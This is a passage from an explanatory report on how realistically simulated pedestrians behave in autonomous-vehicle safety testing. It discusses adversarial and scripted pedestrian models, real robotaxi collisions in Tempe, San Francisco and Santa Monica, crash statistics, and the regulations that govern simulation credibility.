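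Another argument for scripts, that a car able to avoid an absurd pedestrian should also be able to avoid an ordinary one, holds only for some kinds of absurdity. In the earlier worked example, someone walking at 1.4 m/s was in the car's path from 2.2 to 3.5 s after the trigger. Someone sprinting at 3 m/s from the same place would be in it from 1.0 to 1.6 s. A car that never brakes and arrives 3 s after the trigger misses the sprinter but hits the walker, so passing the test with the sprinter doesn't show that the car would avoid the walker.

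The argument works better for a pedestrian who sprints out and then stops in front of the car. *ChatScene* (2024), which uses a language model to write dangerous scenes, includes one who does this from behind a bus stop. They enter the car's path at 1.0 s and stay there, so any braking that avoids them would also avoid the walker. But this holds only if the software brakes the same way for both, and it might recognise a sprinter at once but misread someone who wanders off the kerb looking at a phone.

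### Pedestrians trained to cause a crash

An adversarial pedestrian is one that a developer designs, or a program searches for, to make the car fail. An extreme example comes from *Suicidal Pedestrian* (Yang et al., 2023), in which a simulated pedestrian was trained by reinforcement learning in CARLA to get hit. One version of the reward encouraged any collision, and the other encouraged high-speed collisions. The pedestrian could start anywhere on the map within a limited distance of the car and move freely. Yang and colleagues tested it on two driving systems that had learned to drive by imitation, and reported that it was effective at finding bad decisions by both.

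A test can be useful even if real people don't behave like the simulated pedestrian. If the car drives into a clearly visible person when it had time to stop, the software has a fault, whatever the person was trying to do. But a simulated pedestrian that is rewarded for collisions will also learn to cause ones that provide no information about the software.

This happened in a similar experiment, reported in *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling* (Chen, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2023). The simulated car travelled at 7 m/s and braked when the pedestrian was on the road less than 10 m away. A pedestrian trained with a simple reward for collisions learned to stay on the pavement, where it didn't trigger the brakes, until the car was too close to stop. When the researchers made the reward depend on the force of the impact, the pedestrian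 did much the same, then turned to meet the car head-on.

In the published algorithm, the car brakes at 3.5 m/s², so it needs 7 m to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 5 m ahead and stays in the way, the car will hit them even if it brakes immediately. Braking at 7 m/s² would stop the car in 3.5 m, so the same run would reveal a fault in a car that could brake that hard and didn't. A tester therefore has to check whether a car with good brakes could have avoided each collision.

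Even that check can be too lenient. A car that has no room to stop at 30 km/h might have had room at 20 km/h, and a careful driver would have slowed down beside a row of parked vans. Whether a collision was avoidable depends on how early one expects the car to slow down.

### A jaywalker with six states

The rule-based jaywalker mentioned earlier is less extreme. Muktadir and Jim Whitehead published it in 2022, and Muktadir's dissertation reprints the paper. It is a finite-state machine with six states:

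- **Initialising:** the program chooses where the pedestrian starts and is going.
- **Waiting:** the pedestrian stands at the roadside and judges the gap.
- **Crossing:** a social force pulls the pedestrian towards the other side.
- **Frozen:** the pedestrian stops in the road for a while, for example from panic or after dropping something.
- **Survival:** a collision looks likely, so the pedestrian retreats to an earlier position.
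- **Finished:** the pedestrian has reached the other side.

A published formula for gap acceptance determines when the pedestrian leaves the kerb, with four levels of risk. A "cautious" jaywalker is 20% less likely to go than a "normal" one, a "risky" one is twice as likely, and an "extreme" one never waits. The program also multiplies the true gap by 0.9 to get the perceived gap. According to the paper, this makes the perceived gap longer and the pedestrian more daring, but a factor below 1 makes the gap shorter. If the formula's coefficients have their usual meaning, a normal jaywalker has an even chance of going when the gap is 7.3 s, compared with 6.6 s without the adjustment. At the normal setting, then, most of the difficulty for the car probably comes after the pedestrian steps out.

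In 30 runs in CARLA, the jaywalker sometimes walked up to 20 m to complete a 12 m crossing because it kept retreating. The paper calls the jaywalker's behaviour synthetic yet plausible, but the results don't compare it with that of real people. None of its actions is absurd in itself, since real people sometimes step back from vehicles too. But nobody has established whether people freeze and retreat as often as the jaywalker does, or in the same circumstances.

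### One car tuned on three sets of pedestrians

Adversarial pedestrians can also do harm if developers use them to adjust a car. Wang, Dogar and colleagues, who had compared COMMOTIONS with CARLA's AI walker, tested this by tuning only the braking distance in CARLA's built-in driving controller. This setting determines how close an obstacle has to be before the car makes an emergency stop. The car brakes late if the distance is too short, and brakes for people who would never have been in its way if it is too long.

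The team tuned the setting separately on three sets of encounters:

- **Risky human-like pedestrians** were the eight COMMOTIONS individuals, out of 100, whose PET had fallen below 1.5 s in the team's search for dangerous timings.
- **Random human-like pedestrians** were the same number of COMMOTIONS individuals, each with a random TTA between 6 and 18 s.
- **Jaywalkers** were the same number of encounters with the six-state model at its default risk level, also with random TTAs between 6 and 18 s.

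For each set, the team used an optimisation program to test 60 braking distances between 4 and 25 m and choose the one that delayed the car least, provided that no encounter had a PET under 1.5 s or braking harder than 2.5 m/s². They then tested the original car and the three tuned versions on the same 100 encounters, in which each COMMOTIONS individual appeared at the most dangerous timing the search had found.

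| Braking distance | Minimum PET | Average PET | Runs with hard braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 1.05 s | 2.48 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Tuned on risky human-like pedestrians | 1.80 s | 4.96 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Tuned on random human-like pedestrians | 1.23 s | 5.32 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Tuned on jaywalkers | 1.62 s | 5.52 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Wang and colleagues conclude that it is best to tune the car on risky but human-like pedestrians, because they made it safer without making it overcautious. Tuning on the jaywalkers led the program to choose a much longer braking distance, so the car braked too early and lost five times as much time.

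However, the test was biased towards that conclusion. The eight risky encounters used for tuning were among the 100 used for scoring, and they were the only ones in which the original car's PET had fallen below 1.5 s. The program accepted only settings that kept PET above 1.5 s in those eight, so the minimum of 1.80 s partly just confirms that the tuning met its own requirement. A fair test would have used new pedestrians from the same model, and a stronger one would have used recordings of real people.

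The case for choosing risky pedestrians over random ones depends almost entirely on that minimum, because the car tuned on random pedestrians did slightly better on everything else. A minimum comes from a single run, and COMMOTIONS pedestrians vary from run to run. Wang and colleagues report that the random version also had more PETs clustered near 1.5 s, so the difference is probably real. But with only eight encounters in each set, another random draw could have produced a different setting, since about half of such draws would include none of the risky individuals.

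Comparing random human-like pedestrians with jaywalkers is cleaner, because both sets had random timings from the same range and neither was selected from the scoring encounters for being dangerous. Switching to jaywalkers raised hard braking from 11% to 38%, time lost from 0.04 to 0.25 s, and minimum PET from 1.23 to 1.62 s. This is decent evidence that the choice of pedestrian changes how cautious a tuned car becomes.

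Whether the extra caution is excessive depends on who is crossing. In the final test, all four cars encountered only COMMOTIONS pedestrians, which appear to refuse gaps that many people take. Wang and colleagues did not report how the cars tuned on human-like pedestrians handled the jaywalker. If some real people freeze in the road, a longer braking distance might be justified.

The results lend some support to scripts, because in this case a car tuned on implausible pedestrians also coped with more plausible ones. The car tuned on jaywalkers kept a PET above 1.5 s with all 100 human-like pedestrians, although its tuning had included none of them. It also braked hard less than half as often as the original car. Compared with the car tuned on risky pedestrians, it took 0.2 s longer per encounter and braked hard about twice as often. Passengers would notice the extra braking but not the delay.

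### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three uses of a simulated test. The first is falsification, which means finding any set of circumstances in which the system fails. The suicidal pedestrian is used for this, and it requires no information about how likely those circumstances are. The other two uses are finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Both require a model of how likely each set of circumstances is in the real world.

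*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies that middle option to a car approaching a crosswalk. A program changes the random elements of the scene until the car is in a collision, and learns to favor the most likely sequence of events that leads to one. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it doesn't measure total risk. If the most likely failure happens once in 10,000 crossings and 50 others each happen once in 20,000, fixing the most likely one would remove only about 4% of the collisions.

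Another compromise is to search for scenes that are both dangerous and plausible. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing*, train a model on recorded data to estimate how likely a scene is, and penalise unlikely ones. This should produce fewer scenes in which pedestrians seem to be trying to get hit. But recordings contain few close calls, so the penalty may also steer the search away from dangerous things that people really do.

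Searches for failures also tend to settle on a single failure instead of exploring all the ways a system can fail, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). A thousand simulated collisions with a pedestrian who deliberately steps in front of the car may therefore all show the same failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the probability of failure, because the process also finds individual failures and identifies the most likely one.

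For pedestrians, the calculation is a sum over everything they might do:

P(collision) = Σ P(behaviour) × P(collision given that behaviour)

A script can help measure the second factor, but it contains no information about the first. The tester decides how often each script runs, and a wrong choice can reverse the ranking of two cars. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| What the pedestrian does | Share of real crossings | Share of test runs | Car A hits them | Car B hits them |
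|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses steadily | 95% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Hesitates in the road | 4% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Dashes out | 1% | 4% | 3% | 5% |

On real streets, the collision rates would be:

- **Car A:** 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.03 = 15 per 10,000 crossings
- **Car B:** 0.04 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 9 per 10,000 crossings

In the test, they would be:

- **Car A:** 0.01 × 0.03 + 0.04 × 0.03 = 15 per 10,000 runs
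- **Car B:** 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 21 per 10,000 runs

Car B looks more dangerous in the test, although it is safer on the street. Every pedestrian in the test does something that people do, and the test measures each car's response correctly. The only error is in how often the pedestrians hesitate or dash out. The test is still useful to both developers, because it shows that Car A has trouble with people who hesitate and Car B has trouble with people who dash out.

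A realistic mix of pedestrians would be an inefficient way to find those faults. A tester who runs only the hesitation script needs 99 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing Car A hit someone. With the realistic mix, the tester would need about 2,500 runs for the same chance of seeing that failure, because only one pedestrian in 25 hesitates.

A tester can also combine the two uses by running each script a thousand times, measuring how often the car fails, and multiplying that rate by how often the scripted situation occurs on real roads, according to another source. Importance sampling, one of the methods Corso and colleagues review, similarly simulates dangerous cases more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference. Scripts could be used to estimate real failure rates this way only if the real frequencies were known and the scripted pedestrians avoided the car as well as people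 do.

In a simulation in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavior* (2026), jaywalking made up 13% of the crossings and 62% of the collisions, so a jaywalking pedestrian was about 11 times as likely to be hit as any other. If jaywalking were twice as common and just as dangerous, total collisions would rise by 56%. There were also 30% fewer collisions when the pedestrians learned alongside the car, because they learned to wait when it approached at speed. Better driving therefore can't account for the whole drop.

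Tuning a car needs realistic frequencies too, because every setting is a compromise between protecting people who might step out and braking for people who won't. A developer who uses the jaywalker only to look for faults can examine each failure and decide whether it needs fixing, but an optimisation program that has to pass the jaywalker test in every run will make the car brake as though such people were waiting at every kerb.

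### Rankings that changed with the traffic

Researchers have found that more realistic road users can reverse a ranking, though the evidence concerns simulated cars. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the other vehicles in nuPlan, a benchmark for the software that plans a car's path. The original vehicles follow a simple rule for keeping their distance from the one ahead. The new ones use a model that learned from recorded driving. On a set of hard scenes, the scores of two planning programs changed as follows:

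| Planning program | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, which follows rules | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion-Planner, which learned from data | 68.83 | 75.70 |

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes a similar result by Hagedorn and colleagues. They found that rule-based traffic made planning programs look better than they were, some more than others, and that learned traffic changed how the programs ranked.

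The new rankings may not be the right ones. A program trained on recorded driving may score well in simulated traffic that was also trained on recorded driving, even if it wouldn't be safer on a road. According to the 2026 paper, some parts of the score also reward a car for staying close to what the human driver did in the recording. That puts programs that don't imitate people at a disadvantage, especially when the other vehicles respond and the recorded path becomes harder to follow.

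The original nuPlan benchmark left pedestrians and cyclists unresponsive. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced its simulation, explains that this was because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model".

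## What do collisions and crash rates on real roads say about the gap?

Investigators have documented three collisions between self-driving cars and pedestrians in enough detail to ask whether a better simulated pedestrian would have exposed the fault beforehand. In each case, a simulated pedestrian that followed a fixed path or lay still could have revealed the known or suspected fault, if the tester had put it in the right scene and checked the right thing. The tester would not have needed to model how people decide to cross.

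| Collision | Detection | Prediction | Planning | Simulated pedestrian that could have revealed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Wrong and changing labels | Past movement lost with each new label | No hard braking | Someone wheeling a bicycle straight across, away from a crosswalk |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Wrong location for the woman and for the impact | None reported | Pulling over after the collision | Someone lying in front of the car after an impact |
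| Santa Monica, 2026 | None known | None known | Possibly too fast for the surroundings | A child running out between queuing cars |

### Tempe: a steady walk that the software couldn't predict

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was doing 44 mph when its radar first detected her, 5.6 s before impact. The table shows how the software classified her from then on.

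| Time before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
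| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software gave most types of object a typical goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was usually to continue along the lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Each time the software changed its label for the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, which were evidence that she was moving steadily sideways.

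The software also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still use the person's speed and direction to predict a crossing, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one.

A simulated test could therefore have missed the fault. If the simulator had given the driving software a list of nearby objects with the correct labels, the software might have predicted the crossing and passed. However the pedestrian chose when to cross, a tester needed realistic sensor data for a person with a bicycle, or labels that sometimes changed by mistake, to expose the fault.

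The planning software had a separate fault. It could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car traveling at 44 mph needs about 41 m to stop, so it has to start braking about 2.1 s before it would reach the pedestrian. The software detected an emergency only 1.2 s before impact, then delayed braking for a second because Uber had added a delay to guard against false alarms. Since the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

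The car's human operator was supposed to step in, but she was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor.

Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Their training included scripted pedestrians (motorised dummies) and practice at spotting jaywalkers on a closed course. But Uber's software wasn't designed to account for jaywalkers.

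After the crash, Volvo, which built the car, ran simulations to test whether its standard emergency braking would have helped. Uber had switched that system off so it wouldn't interfere with Uber's own. Volvo tried 20 versions of the woman's walk, all in a straight line at a constant speed, and assumed ideal sensors. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

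A script is a reasonable substitute for the real woman here, because she apparently took no evasive action. But in the 17 successes, braking prevented a collision by giving her time to walk clear, so the car might still have hit someone who froze on seeing it. Uber also re-ran the crash with newer software, using the woman's known positions, and the car braked in time. This is good evidence that the changes would have prevented this crash, but much weaker evidence that they would protect people who cross differently.

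### San Francisco: what the car did next

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The human-driven car was in the next lane, one car length ahead of the robotaxi (Carrier Management, 2024). The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the robotaxi pulled over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

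Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise hired to find the cause, identified three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and had the car's position wrong. These errors led to a planning fault, in which the car pulled over. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because of this fault. In a document from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Cruise explains that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

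A model of crossing decisions would have added nothing, because another car knocked the woman in front of the robotaxi, and a motionless body on the road needs no behaviour model. But the simulation has to continue after the impact, and the test oracle has to check what the car does next. The measures in the experiments described earlier, such as collision rate and PET, don't cover that, so a car that stops and stays put would score no better on them than one that drives on.

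NHTSA had also found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. A simulated pedestrian who responds to the car could be more useful for such faults, because a car that edges forward may make people stop, hurry or turn back.

### Santa Monica: how slow is slow enough?

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The girl got out of the fifth car in a queue at a stop sign, then crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it, into the path of the robotaxi coming the other way at 17 mph. She had almost crossed its path from the left when it hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

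Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. Waymo estimates from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both drivers braked at 8 m/s², braking about a quarter of a second sooner would account for the difference.

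This comparison takes the 17 mph as given, but a slightly slower car would probably not have hit her at all. Under constant braking:

final speed² = initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × distance

Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square of the speed by 17² − 6² = 253. A car braking just as hard from the same point would have stopped in time from any speed up to √253, or 15.9 mph. The limit where the collision happened was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. This estimate is rough, because the speeds are rounded and real braking isn't constant, but it suggests that the car would have stopped in time if it had kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet.

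NHTSA opened an inquiry into the same issue five days after the collision. In its *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency set out to establish whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time, with children about. NHTSA describes the child as running from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. NTSB still lists the crash as under investigation and has not given a probable cause, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have closed its inquiry.

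A pedestrian stepping out from behind a vehicle is already a standard scripted scene, and a version with a running child could have reproduced this collision. Whether the car passed would depend on the test oracle. The car would pass if the standard were an attentive human driving at the same speed, but might fail if the standard were to slow down near a school.

How much the car should slow down depends on how often children run out between queuing cars at drop-off time, and a script can't provide that frequency.

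### Later cases in 2026

The Santa Monica crash was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Later reports from 2026 are less useful for judging simulated pedestrians. In July, a woman pushing a cart across a Los Angeles street was critically injured in a crash involving a Waymo car, but by Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), another car hit her, then swerved across the road into the robotaxi.

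In August, a two-year-old fell over in a San Francisco crosswalk as a Waymo car approached, and the car stopped within 13 feet of her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). Her father thought the car had nearly run her over, but Waymo maintains that it wouldn't have hit her. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to the behaviour that simple scripts leave out, because a pedestrian scripted to walk steadily to the far side never falls over. The six-state jaywalker, which can freeze in the road, would have matched the girl's behaviour more closely. Because the car stopped, the incident isn't evidence of a fault that testing had missed.

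A more worrying problem is that robotaxis in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Waymo changed its software, but most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which it said the fix was fully in place.

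Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so the fault would not show up in a count of injured pedestrians. A simulated test with a stationary bus and no pedestrian could reveal it if the test checked whether the car stopped.

### Seven injury crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo's overall record with pedestrians is very good. By June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver and been involved in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. The company estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas. That is one every 39 million miles for Waymo, compared with one every 2.9 million for human drivers. The Santa Monica collision is presumably one of the seven.

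Chance can't account for the difference between seven crashes and the expected 93, even though seven is a small number. If pedestrian injury crashes occur independently, a count of seven has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8 to 14.4, which is 84% to 97% below the expected number. The interval doesn't include any uncertainty in the 93, which depends on an estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without adjusting for those unreported crashes, the expected number would be about 63 and the reduction 89%.

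Waymo did this analysis itself, using crash reports that it must file with NHTSA and that other researchers can check. The research behind it has been peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, according to Quartz (2026). Quartz also notes that the record is limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would report to the police. That figure is consistent with the 93% reduction for pedestrians but doesn't confirm it, because it covers crashes of every type. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than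 Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), IIHS also warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of robotaxis.

Such records depend on companies reporting fully. Cruise says California suspended the company's driverless permits partly because the state believed Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### Why a low rate doesn't validate the simulated pedestrians

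A crash rate measures how well the whole system works where the company deploys it. It depends on the car's driving, the choice of streets and the efforts of real people to avoid being hit. A company with poor simulated pedestrians could still achieve a low rate by making its cars generally cautious, finding faults during road tests with a human at the wheel, or avoiding streets where the cars do badly.

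The car that Wang and colleagues tuned on jaywalkers is a small example. Someone who looked only at its safety record would have had no reason to suspect that its test pedestrians were unrealistic.

The low rate is still some evidence that Waymo did not rely on simulations that were badly wrong about ordinary crossings. If it had, its cars would probably have injured more than seven people in 271 million miles. The rate is much weaker evidence about rare behaviour. A type of pedestrian behaviour that led to no injuries in all that driving could still lead to as many as one every 90 million miles. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace there would be an injury roughly every five months.

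Road records are also slow to show whether a software update has made the cars more dangerous to pedestrians. At the present rate, Waymo would expect 2.6 pedestrian injury crashes in its next 100 million miles, a distance its cars would cover in about six months. An update that doubled the danger would raise the expected number to 5.2, but even with no change in safety, there is a 12% chance of five or more crashes. Developers who want to know before they release an update have to rely on other evidence, including simulation, so the validity of the simulated pedestrians matters a great deal.

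Companies don't appear to have published which pedestrian models they use in release tests, how they checked those models against people, or how much their release decisions depend on them. Waymo describes its crash statistics as a retrospective check and says it judges readiness by the methods in its Safety Case, its structured argument that the cars are safe enough to deploy. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the company also disclosed more about how its driving software predicts what other road users will do. That software is separate from the pedestrians it meets in simulation. Waymo's public benchmark for simulated road users doesn't provide the missing information either, because the models that outside teams enter may not resemble the ones the company uses.

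## What should a safety assessment show about its simulated pedestrians?

No official test or regulation appears to require manufacturers to show that their simulated pedestrians decide when to cross the way people do. Several do require evidence that the simulation tools are credible, meaning that the results match reality closely enough for the purpose. A simulator could meet that standard by reproducing a car's braking accurately, even if its pedestrians follow a script.

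### Tests with dummies

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets out the automatic-braking tests that count towards the safety ratings of new cars in Europe. The pedestrian is a dummy on a moving platform. In the crossing tests, an adult walks from the near side of the road at 5 km/h or runs from the far side at 8 km/h, and a child comes out from behind parked vehicles at 5 km/h. The car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h. The laboratory times the dummy so that a car that didn't brake would hit it at a chosen point along the car's front. Like a scripted pedestrian in a simulation, the dummy follows a set path at a set speed, to within 5 cm and 0.2 km/h.

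Some tests vary the crossing slightly by making the dummy move 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower, start a quarter closer, or cross at a different angle. In one variation in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), the adult from the near side moves at 8 km/h and starts 4 m from the middle of the car's path. Ignoring the time needed to reach full speed, the dummy covers that distance in 1.8 s, compared with 2.9 s at 5 km/h. These variations can expose software that copes only with the standard speed, but they don't make the dummy hesitate or turn back.

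Carmakers predict how their car will do in each test, and Euro NCAP checks a random sample on the track. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) gives the rules for making these predictions by simulation. The simulated pedestrian must be the same size as the dummy used on the track. In the main crossing tests, the time to collision when emergency braking starts must differ by no more than 0.25 s between the simulated and real cars, and the impact speed by no more than 1 m/s. These limits are provisional. At least 75% of the track checks in each group of tests must meet the criteria.

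The 75% rule allows a lot of disagreement about pedestrians. The 2026 protocol lists 59 track checks in the crossing group, of which 30 involve pedestrians and the rest cyclists, motorcycles or cars. If a carmaker simulated the whole group, 14 checks could fail the criteria without breaking the 75% rule, and all 14 could be pedestrian tests.

To predict the result of a dummy test, a simulated pedestrian should match the dummy. One that hesitated like a person would make the prediction worse. But the match is not evidence of how the car would handle real people. Carmakers can also assume that the simulated sensors recognise everything perfectly, and a simulation that assumes this couldn't have exposed the changing labels in the Tempe crash.

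The 2024 US rule on automatic emergency braking relies on track tests with dummies that stand still or move at set speeds. It covers the braking systems of ordinary cars and sets no standard for simulated pedestrians.

### Rules for driverless cars

The EU comes closest to asking about behaviour. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), manufacturers need approval for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, which authorities can't grant on the basis of simulation alone. Authorities must also run or witness a minimum set of physical tests. In one, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h, sometimes with an object such as a ball or a shopping bag nearby. In car parks, a dummy comes out from behind an obstruction at the same speed.

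The regulation's section on simulation tools lists five properties for assessors to examine: what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce the target data, whether the data and algorithms are sound, what training users need, and whether the tools suit the vehicle and its operating conditions. An assessor could use the accuracy requirement to ask for data on real pedestrians, but a manufacturer could instead meet it with data on braking and sensors.

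Another passage requires evidence for the assumptions behind test scenarios, such as data collected during development or studies of real accidents. This requirement should cover a pedestrian's walking speed or the distance at which they step out, but it doesn't clearly cover how they decide whether to cross. The examples of evidence mention realistic driving behaviour but not how pedestrians behave.

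This gap matters because the regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. To show through simulation that the risk is no higher, a manufacturer needs to estimate the rate of harm, which depends on how often pedestrians behave in each way.

In March 2026 the EU removed its limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking it would approve, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet Parking* (2026). Manufacturers can now sell these systems in large numbers, which makes the car-park test more important.

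The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They are a UN Regulation, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States can write into their own law.

The UN Regulation is not yet in force. Member countries of the underlying treaty have six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the draft will become UN Regulation No. 185 at the end of January 2027.

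UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to show, through simulation, track tests and road trials, that the car drives at least as safely as a competent human. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN texts rely more on safety management, a structured safety argument and monitoring after launch than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A June proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the purpose and limitations of each set of simulation tools. If the simulated pedestrians can't judge a gap in traffic, that is surely such a limitation, and an assessor could reasonably expect to see it listed.

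The UN was still drafting a guide to interpreting both texts in 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The guide is meant to advise manufacturers on evidence, so it would be a natural place to specify what they should show about simulated pedestrians.

China published its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, in August, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), an interview in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. China's representative at the UN talks said the standard is based on the draft Global Technical Regulation, with more detailed provisions added. The standard therefore probably requires credible simulation tools, but the added provisions could go further.

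| Test or rule | Status in December 2026 | Must simulation tools be credible? | Must simulated pedestrians behave like people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | In use | Yes, if the carmaker uses them for predictions | No, they must match a dummy |
| US automatic-braking rule | Issued in 2024 | Not covered | No |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Yes | Not explicitly, but scenario assumptions need evidence |
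| UN Regulation No. 185 | Open to objections until late January 2027 | Yes | No such requirement reported |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | In force from July 2027 | Probably | Unclear |

### A sequence of checks

An assessor who wants evidence about behaviour could ask for four things, starting with the cheapest:

1. The simulated pedestrian reproduces the known regularities in how people cross.
2. Its decisions and movements vary as much as people's do, at places that supplied no data for building the model.
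3. It responds sensibly to driving that it hasn't met before.
4. Simulated and physical tests find the same failures and rank cars in the same order.

To check whether simulated pedestrians reproduce known regularities in how people cross, a tester changes one thing at a time, such as the car's time to arrival, and counts how often the pedestrian crosses. This mainly shows whether the crossing rate changes in the right direction. Wang, Ebel and colleagues ran 100 trials per condition to test how their simulated pedestrian, which learned to cross by trial and error, responded to gaps and yielding cars. If the true crossing rate is 50%, 100 trials will usually give a rate between 40% and 60%, which is precise enough to show a strong trend but not to check the rate itself.

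Their model's crossing times also differed from those in the human data. The researchers attribute this partly to different starting positions and to simulated cars whose speed fluctuated. They may be right, but confirming this requires recreating the human experiment exactly, with the same starting position and car movements.

A safety assessment should show that its simulated pedestrians match the distribution of real pedestrians' behavior, because a model can get the average right and still have far too few risky pedestrians. Suppose the shortest gap in traffic that real people will accept averages 4 s and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 s. About 9% of people would then accept a 2 s gap. In a simulated population with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5 s, only about 3 people in 100,000 would, so the car would hardly ever meet the pedestrians it most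 needs to be tested on.

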